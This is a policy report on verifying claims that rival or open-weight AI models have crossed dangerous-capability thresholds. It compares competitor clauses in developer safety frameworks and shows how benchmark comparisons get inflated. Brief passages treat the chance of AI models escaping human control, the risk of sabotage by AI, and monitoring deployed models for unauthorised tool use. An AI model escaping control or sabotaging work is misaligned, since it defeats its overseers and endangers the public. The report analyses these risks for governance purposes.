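# Verifying claims that a rival or open-weight AI model has already crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

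## What is being claimed when a developer says a rival already has a dangerous capability?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, policies that name certain dangerous abilities and commit the company to stronger protections for any model that has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those protections are required. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, reports that thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. At least six of the thirteen had a competitor clause, an explicit or implied provision for taking rivals' models into account. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model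 with weak protections, one developer's stronger protections may not make the public much safer.

A competitor clause makes a developer's duties depend on a fact about somebody else's model, and people tend to state that fact loosely. "They already have it" might mean that the model scored high on a test, that it can help someone build a weapon, or that it will probably have the capability next year.

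### Thresholds and what they trigger

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the case for this design in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Because the dangers have not yet materialised, it argues, a trigger fixed in advance keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late. Crossing a threshold does not by itself rule out release, which depends on whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards in place.

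Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to screen inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, exempt trusted users from the screening, keep searching for weaknesses in these protections, and tighten security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar level, called High, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

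OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at this level in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that test material might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working break-ins.

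The Critical designation called for safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also isolated its development systems more strictly and now monitors all of the released model's tool use for unauthorised behaviour (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). These definitions may change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way, though OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to Astra two weeks later.

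### Evaluations, access and baselines

An evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI uses quick automated tests as stand-ins for the real danger, with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. Where necessary, it follows these tests with slower work such as expert probing or laboratory trials. The result depends partly on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real-world use.

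How much of this an outsider can attempt depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it and modify it, so a competitor can test it as thoroughly as budget allows. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Their results also depend on system-level safeguards, which are the filters and monitors that the developer places around the model. If the service refuses a dangerous question, the outsider learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could have answered.

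Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk it poses. The baseline might be people working without AI, the world in some past year, the developer's own previous model, or a rival's model. The choice of baseline affects whether a rival's release can change a model's marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a 2021 baseline, so nothing a rival releases now can move OpenAI's own model back below the threshold. A rival's release can only affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires of itself.

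If a rival's model is the baseline, the permitted level of risk rises whenever a rival does something reckless. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The Frontier Model Forum worries about a related problem, "risk creep", in which many models each add an increase in risk small enough to pass, and the increases add up. But a baseline fixed at some past year handicaps the developers who keep to it while others do not, and it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

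### Four different claims

A developer who says that a rival is "already there" could mean any of the following:

- The rival's model scores as well as the developer's own on benchmarks, meaning standard tests. This is a parity claim.
- The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
- People can use the rival's model without safeguards comparable to the developer's own.
- The rival's model will cross the threshold soon.

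Claims about benchmark scores are the easiest to check, at least when both models were given the same test under the same conditions. A claim that a model has crossed a threshold is about what people could do with it, or what it could do alone, outside any test. A claim that people can use the model without safeguards is separate, because a company might keep a model well past the threshold in its own data centre and give nobody outside access. Releasing a model's weights comes close to settling this claim, since anyone who downloads them can leave off the filters and try to train the refusals away. A forecast is about a model that may not exist yet, and the rival might stop or add safeguards before release. Forecasts have still mattered in practice, since Anthropic's May 2025 policy extended to a rival that was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.

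Two models can get the same benchmark score without being equally dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if its help lets novices finish laboratory work that they could not finish otherwise. Developer A's model correctly answers 84 of 100 written questions on laboratory technique, and so does developer B's open-weight model. A then recruits 60 novices, gives them a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and splits them into three groups of 20. In the group with only the internet, 3 novices finish, compared with 11 in the group with A's model and 4 in the group with B's. Suppose larger trials show the same pattern. Both models do well on the written questions, which contain every relevant detail, but novices in the laboratory describe their failures badly. A's model responds with the follow-up question that uncovers the mistake, while B's model answers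 only the question it was given. A can truthfully say that B has matched it on the benchmark, even though B's model is still below the threshold.

Even developers testing their own models, with full access to them, have trouble telling from quick tests whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't let it argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, likewise says that some evaluations can help rule out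 that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

OpenAI made a parity claim when it assessed gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models. It retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the evaluations one or more existing open models already came close to the retrained version's results. That is a reasonable argument about how much one more release adds, but it doesn't show that the existing models had reached High, since the retrained model had not reached it.

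Comparing a rival's model with one that its developer has classed as High can also mislead. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks with tools, as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards included refusing prompts that might be intended to help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. If a rival's model equalled ChatGPT agent on every test, it too might have crossed the High threshold, but the results would not establish that it had.

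### From a rival's ability to weaker safeguards

Even a sound finding that a rival has crossed a threshold does not justify relaxing anything. Williams and colleagues break the full inference into three steps, each of which the developer has to establish:

1. The rival's model has exceeded a capability threshold.
2. The rival's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

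The rest of this report is about the first step, which is hard even on its own. Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter protections, while the company was still determining whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. An outside competitor often has to rely on published reports, which may be incomplete, use tests that aren't comparable, or present the model too favorably.

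A developer that gets the first step right can still misjudge the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some protections confidential, and observing a model's behavior will not reveal all of them. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection with different techniques, so the absence of a familiar technique is only weak evidence that a rival's model is less protected. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a confident verdict on a competitor's safeguards doubtful.

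The claim about total risk can be wrong even if the rival's model is as dangerous and unguarded as the developer believes. For misuse, it holds only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker who has never heard of the more dangerous model, or who cannot manage the hardware for an open-weight one, may well use a famous chatbot if its developer loosens the filters. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, the number of people exposed grows with each unguarded model. For loss of control, the risks add up. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second, independent model has the same chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

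These arguments rest on plausible accounts of how misuse and accidents happen, without data on how attackers choose between models, so the size of the effect is unknown. In a serious counterargument, Anthropic holds that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Its argument is a reason to have some kind of competitor clause, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence about the rival should be.

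### Who pays for a mistake

A developer can get the first step wrong in two directions. A false positive, in the sense used from here on, is concluding that a rival has crossed a threshold when it has not. A false negative is concluding that a rival has not crossed when it has. (Williams and colleagues use "false negative" for a different error, underrating a rival's safeguards.)

A false positive mostly harms the public. The developer relaxes its protections because it believes the dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, and may then become the first to release it. Until something goes wrong, the developer benefits by saving money and shipping sooner.

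A false negative first hurts the developer, which keeps up expensive safeguards that a competitor does without and may lose time and customers. It also hurts the developer's users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. The public is harmed too, because governments and defenders who believe that no one without safeguards has the capability yet will prepare for it late.

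Caution about a rival's model can also have the opposite effect to caution about one's own. OpenAI has treated its own models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, which led to more protection. If a developer made the same assumption about a rival's model, then under a competitor clause that assumption would favour weaker safeguards on the developer's own model.

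## Which rules let a rival's model change a developer's duties, and what proof do they ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have detailed competitor clauses, but the clauses now require evidence for opposite purposes. OpenAI must confirm that a rival's model is dangerous before it can weaken its own safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if it has either clear evidence that its rivals are behind or strong evidence that every rival at or near the same level can contain catastrophic risk. When nobody can tell what a rival's model can do, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic usually has no duty to wait.

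### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI put its clause in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, in the version dated April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

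- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause requires that the rival has already built the system, even if it hasn't released it, so a forecast is not enough. OpenAI's public summary of the clause, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower and covers only a developer that releases a high-risk system. The difference matters because outsiders can learn much less about an unreleased model, and criminals can't switch to it unless somebody steals it.

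The rival's system also has to reach High or Critical as OpenAI defines those levels. Other companies define their thresholds differently, so a rival that announces it has crossed its own has not necessarily crossed OpenAI's. For automating AI research, for example, Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which effective scale, a measure combining computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 9² = 81-fold growth. By the same calculation, a fivefold pace kept up for a year would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold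 growth.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear what happens if the rival's model is only at High and OpenAI's own is at Critical. Taken literally, the wording would let OpenAI reconsider its cybersecurity requirements in general, including those for a Critical model such as Astra, if a rival's model is at High in cybersecurity. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, because the rival's weaker model, even without safeguards, would be a poor substitute for OpenAI's stronger one.

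The overall-risk condition also has to limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, because the requirement to stay more protective than a rival may allow a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 25 and still be more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could collapse suddenly if a single defector led many other companies to lower their protections at the same time.

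OpenAI doesn't explain how it would confirm that a rival had crossed a threshold. None of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues compared explains how to do this either. OpenAI does describe in some detail how it tests its own models. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for deeper testing. OpenAI could do much of this with a rival's open-weight model, but with a closed model it would need the rival to supply the non-refusing version. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish its evidence that the rival crossed the threshold. It would tell the public that it had changed its safeguards and give some information to support the claim that they were still stronger than the rival's.

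OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account with less proof. Under section 4.2 of the framework, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds. It relies on "any public evidence" about those models' safeguards. OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation of the crossing for this purpose. It also does not specifically promise to disclose that a rival's model changed the decision, although it generally publishes its reasoning for major deployments.

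OpenAI doesn't say that section 4.3 governs every case in which a rival's model affects the outcome, though it may intend that. A group that found some safeguards sufficient partly because the baseline was already high might not think it had adjusted anything, so the strict wording of section 4.3 may not cover every case.

The clause applies only to OpenAI's voluntary policy. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protections. Proof that a rival had been reckless would not by itself satisfy that rule.

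### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic started with a stricter promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's model would then add little further risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. It set no standard of proof for any of this.

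Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. For each threshold, the company now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. This makes little difference for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard anyway. The gap is much wider for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and report on the results.

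In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argued that this was less of a break than it looked, because Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the company had made commitments it could not drop.

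Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still used it in mid-November. Rivals' models matter in two parts of it, the Risk Reports and Appendix A.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing its models every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems pose risks anyway, it must include a competitive landscape analysis in the report. This analysis covers what Anthropic knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with those of competitors. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It sets no minimum for how much it has to know for this comparison.

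The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve these reports. If the argument from rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. They have less direct responsibility for shipping the product, but the extra approval step doesn't give them better evidence, and they may have little beyond what rivals publish.

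Outside checking is also limited. Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions so significant that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Without such a request, Anthropic could rely on a rival's ability in biology and no outsider would have to examine the comparison.

Appendix A contains the commitments that depend directly on competitors. Anthropic uses the term "highly capable" there for a model past the automated-research threshold, so the commitments to delay have nothing to do with whether a rival can help people make biological weapons. Anthropic commits to the following:

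- **When it leads:** if it has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **When competitors are careful:** if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It will delay as needed to do this.
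- **When a competitor has a better protection:** if it has strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better and that it could adopt the protection at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

### What happens when evidence is missing

The provisions differ in what a developer must know, who makes the decision and what the public finds out:

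| Provision | Evidence about rivals | Who decides | What the developer publishes | Result if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The change, and support for the claim that its safeguards remain stronger | Safeguards stay |
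| OpenAI, section 4.2 | A review of rivals' deployed models past the thresholds, and any public evidence of their safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | General reasoning for major deployments | No rule stated |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Whatever it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role | The analysis, possibly with redactions | No rule stated |
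| Anthropic, Appendix A, when it leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on applying the policy | Nothing specific to this commitment | This commitment to delay does not apply |

The requirement for confirmation in section 4.3 is consistent with OpenAI's caution about its own models, because both favour stronger safeguards when the evidence is poor. OpenAI has treated its models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. In August 2026, for example, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

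In Appendix A, Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether one of the scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement. If it can't get clear evidence that its rivals are behind, its commitment to delay when it leads never takes effect. That commitment is also easier to end than to trigger, because Anthropic needs clear evidence to trigger it but can stop once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive developer could prevent it from applying.

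There is a reasonable case for this design. If Anthropic had to delay whenever it was unsure about its rivals, it might have to delay most of the time, and a less careful developer could take the lead. Anthropic's own plans, including its filters and security measures against biological misuse, also apply whatever its rivals are doing. The evidence about rivals affects only whether Anthropic has to go beyond those plans. Still, a commitment that applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence about other companies may not apply very often.

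This became a practical problem in November 2026. Zinner reported that Anthropic had told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met its automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

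The first half of the "in the lead" scenario may therefore hold, if Anthropic will imminently develop such a model. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which looks very hard to get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it could conclude only that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed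 it.

If people with that much access to one company can't be sure where it stands, Anthropic is unlikely to get clear evidence about where several competitors will soon stand. Some of the most useful information is also what companies most want to hide from each other. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to Zinner. Its competitors presumably have the same reason to hide their forecasts from Anthropic.

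OpenAI probably could not use Anthropic's announcement to weaken its own safeguards under section 4.3. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already built the system, and Anthropic was describing what it expected from future models. The doubling that Anthropic announced also falls well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI's High level for AI research is lower, but it concerns a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, which Anthropic's filing could not establish. OpenAI would still have to show that Anthropic lacked comparable safeguards.

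Anthropic can choose to delay even when Appendix A doesn't require it. In April 2026, after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, the company clarified that it could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate. By version 3.4, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. It did something like this in November, when it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic can judge its own progress without knowing anything about its rivals. But a freedom to pause is much weaker than a commitment, because Anthropic can decide not to use it.

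### Rules that build rivals into the baseline

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published or updated a framework in February 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may not be current policy, but it shows other ways a rival's model can change a developer's duties.

Meta set its most serious threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, Meta's model would not meet that threshold if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario. The safeguards tied to the threshold would then not be required, even though Meta had made no decision to weaken them. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for its own criteria, avoided this problem when choosing which risks to track. It considers whether someone could cause the harm with existing tools but without access to frontier AI, so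 a rival's frontier model can't take a risk off the list.

Microsoft considered how much a model added to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction similarly required material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Under either rule, a strong open-weight release could make a developer's next model look less dangerous by comparison. A developer that knows little about what is already available has less reason to discount its own model's abilities, which is the safer result. But it may wrongly conclude from poor evidence, such as a benchmark score, that the same help is already available.

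Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. A rival could therefore affect Google DeepMind's duties by declining to adopt similar protocols, even if the rival had not crossed any capability threshold.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, contains a more explicit comparison. Signatories commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access, except for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

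The Code's exemption applies only if a developer's model is inferior to the best open-weight model, so a model that equals it does not qualify. The exemption covers security and leaves the Code's other safety commitments in place. Because the comparison is with an open-weight model, the developer can run the tests itself. Deciding what counts as inferior is harder. A model might be worse than an open-weight rival at coding and mathematics but better at virology, and an average score would hide the one ability that made it worth stealing. If the developer can't show that its model is inferior, the sensible reading is that the developer has to keep protecting it.

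### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

There seems to be no public case of a developer weakening its safeguards under one of these provisions. OpenAI would have to acknowledge any adjustment under section 4.3, and it does not appear to have done so. Section 4.2 offers it an easier route that would leave less of a trace, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that OpenAI hasn't used that one.

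In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic compared its risks with those of rivals but did not base its overall decision to continue on a claim that rivals were equally dangerous. It assessed both the risk its systems added beyond that from other developers' systems and the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. It judged the risk to be very low for automated research, very low but not negligible for sabotage by AI and for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic justified continuing by citing those low risks and the benefits of its work.

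The August 2026 report also covers both kinds of risk, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In its review of the section on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Anthropic's policy requires a competitive landscape analysis only if the absolute risk is high, so the company didn't need to base its case on rivals' actions, at least for automated research.

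Competition has already changed Anthropic's duties in a more basic way, through the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what other developers do, and gave its worry about pausing alone as the reason. It had not yet faced that situation but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise based on a forecast about the industry, without having to confirm that any particular rival had crossed a threshold.

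## How far can a developer's own claim to match a rival be trusted?

The easiest evidence to get about a rival's model is the table of benchmark scores that its developer publishes at launch. Even if every score is accurate, the table can make the model look better than it is, because the developer chose the tests, the settings and the models to compare with. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, are examples. Both developers admitted that their models were behind the leaders, and other people then made bolder claims.

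### What inflates the comparison

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or carrying out tasks with tools, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Developers set many of their capability thresholds in those fields, so the results would be of little use under a competitor clause even if they were all correct. If a developer has picked favourable tests, its model will do worse on tests chosen by somebody else, ideally someone who hasn't yet seen any results.

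The scoring rule can determine which models appear to be ahead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) changed how a cybersecurity benchmark scores its tasks. At one stage of the benchmark, the median open-weight model led the median closed model by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original rule, but trailed it by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new one.

Developers can also test their own model under better conditions than its rivals. Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, ran its own model and its open-weight competitors at their maximum reasoning setting, but ran three of five closed models at medium. The report disclosed this and still found that open-weight models trail closed ones, so the lower setting doesn't undermine its conclusion, though it would undermine a claim to have matched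 one of those three.

Evaluators can check a developer's claim to match a rival by running both models under equivalent conditions and seeing whether the gap changes. Moonshot's claim passes this check in the two cases where its figures allow one. Its model K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a coding test, with Moonshot's scaffold and 67.3 with another developer's. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's scaffold than with Moonshot's.

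Refusals are harder to correct for, and they matter more when the question is about dangerous abilities. The in-house coding test has 80 tasks, some on cybersecurity. Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*, discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stopped 10 of the tasks, and that Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback model. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test by 72.9 to 64.8, a lead equivalent to six or seven tasks. If each of the 10 stopped tasks scored zero, they alone could account for that lead.

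Some tests can no longer separate strong models from weaker ones because nearly all models score high on them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found this pattern when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. DeepSeek R1, an older and weaker model, scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro but only 16.7% on Cybench, a sign that MMLU-Pro was saturated. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests that companies often cited in their marketing. DeepSeek's April table still included two of the three.

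Contamination raises a model's score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will score 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72%. Contamination shows up when the model does worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and its score drops further than a rival's. A held-out benchmark, whose questions the tester keeps from the public, makes this comparison possible. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of held-out material in its index to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game.

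Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is a different sort of problem because it can make the weaker model better. It inflates a parity claim when someone assumes that the weaker model has also caught up in areas it never copied. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's best outputs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, such training might leave K3 strong on general tests but weak on hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Moonshot could have collected only a few good answers to them.

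*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the leading US models. That fits the accusation, but it's weak evidence for it. K3 also did badly on very hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no obvious reason to block, so it may be weaker on hard problems in general. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a warning for anyone applying a competitor clause, because if a rival did learn from a model with filters, its general scores will overstate the abilities the filters were meant to block.

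### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several other models. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, V4 Pro scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. V4 Pro had a slightly higher rating than GPT-5.4 in competitive programming, 3206 to 3168, but did much worse on a hard mathematics test called Apex, 38.3% to 54.1%. DeepSeek estimated from the reasoning tests that it was about three to six months behind the leading models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

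CAISI (2026) read DeepSeek's figures as putting V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's own tests put it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. In other words, V4 Pro had a capability lag of about eight months, meaning that the leading models had reached its level eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. These are its results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6:

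| Benchmark | What it tests | Held out? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | No | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | No | 90% | 91% | −1 |
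| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software problems | No | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | No | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Yes | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Yes, apart from limited exposure | 46% | 63% | −17 |

Only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified also appeared in DeepSeek's main comparison. On the seven tests it left out, V4 Pro narrowly beat Opus 4.6 four times and lost badly three times. DeepSeek therefore omitted the three tests on which its model looked worst, but it hadn't simply left out the tests that would make its model look weak.

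V4 Pro nearly equals Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public test, but trails it by 16 points on PortBench, which is held out. Saturation can explain much of this contrast, which looks like a sign of contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 87% on GPQA-Diamond, only four points below Opus 4.6, but was 19 points below it on PortBench. GPQA-Diamond therefore couldn't have revealed much of a gap even if V4 Pro had never seen the questions. PortBench also tests a different skill. To isolate contamination, someone would have to test both models on new science questions as hard as the old ones.

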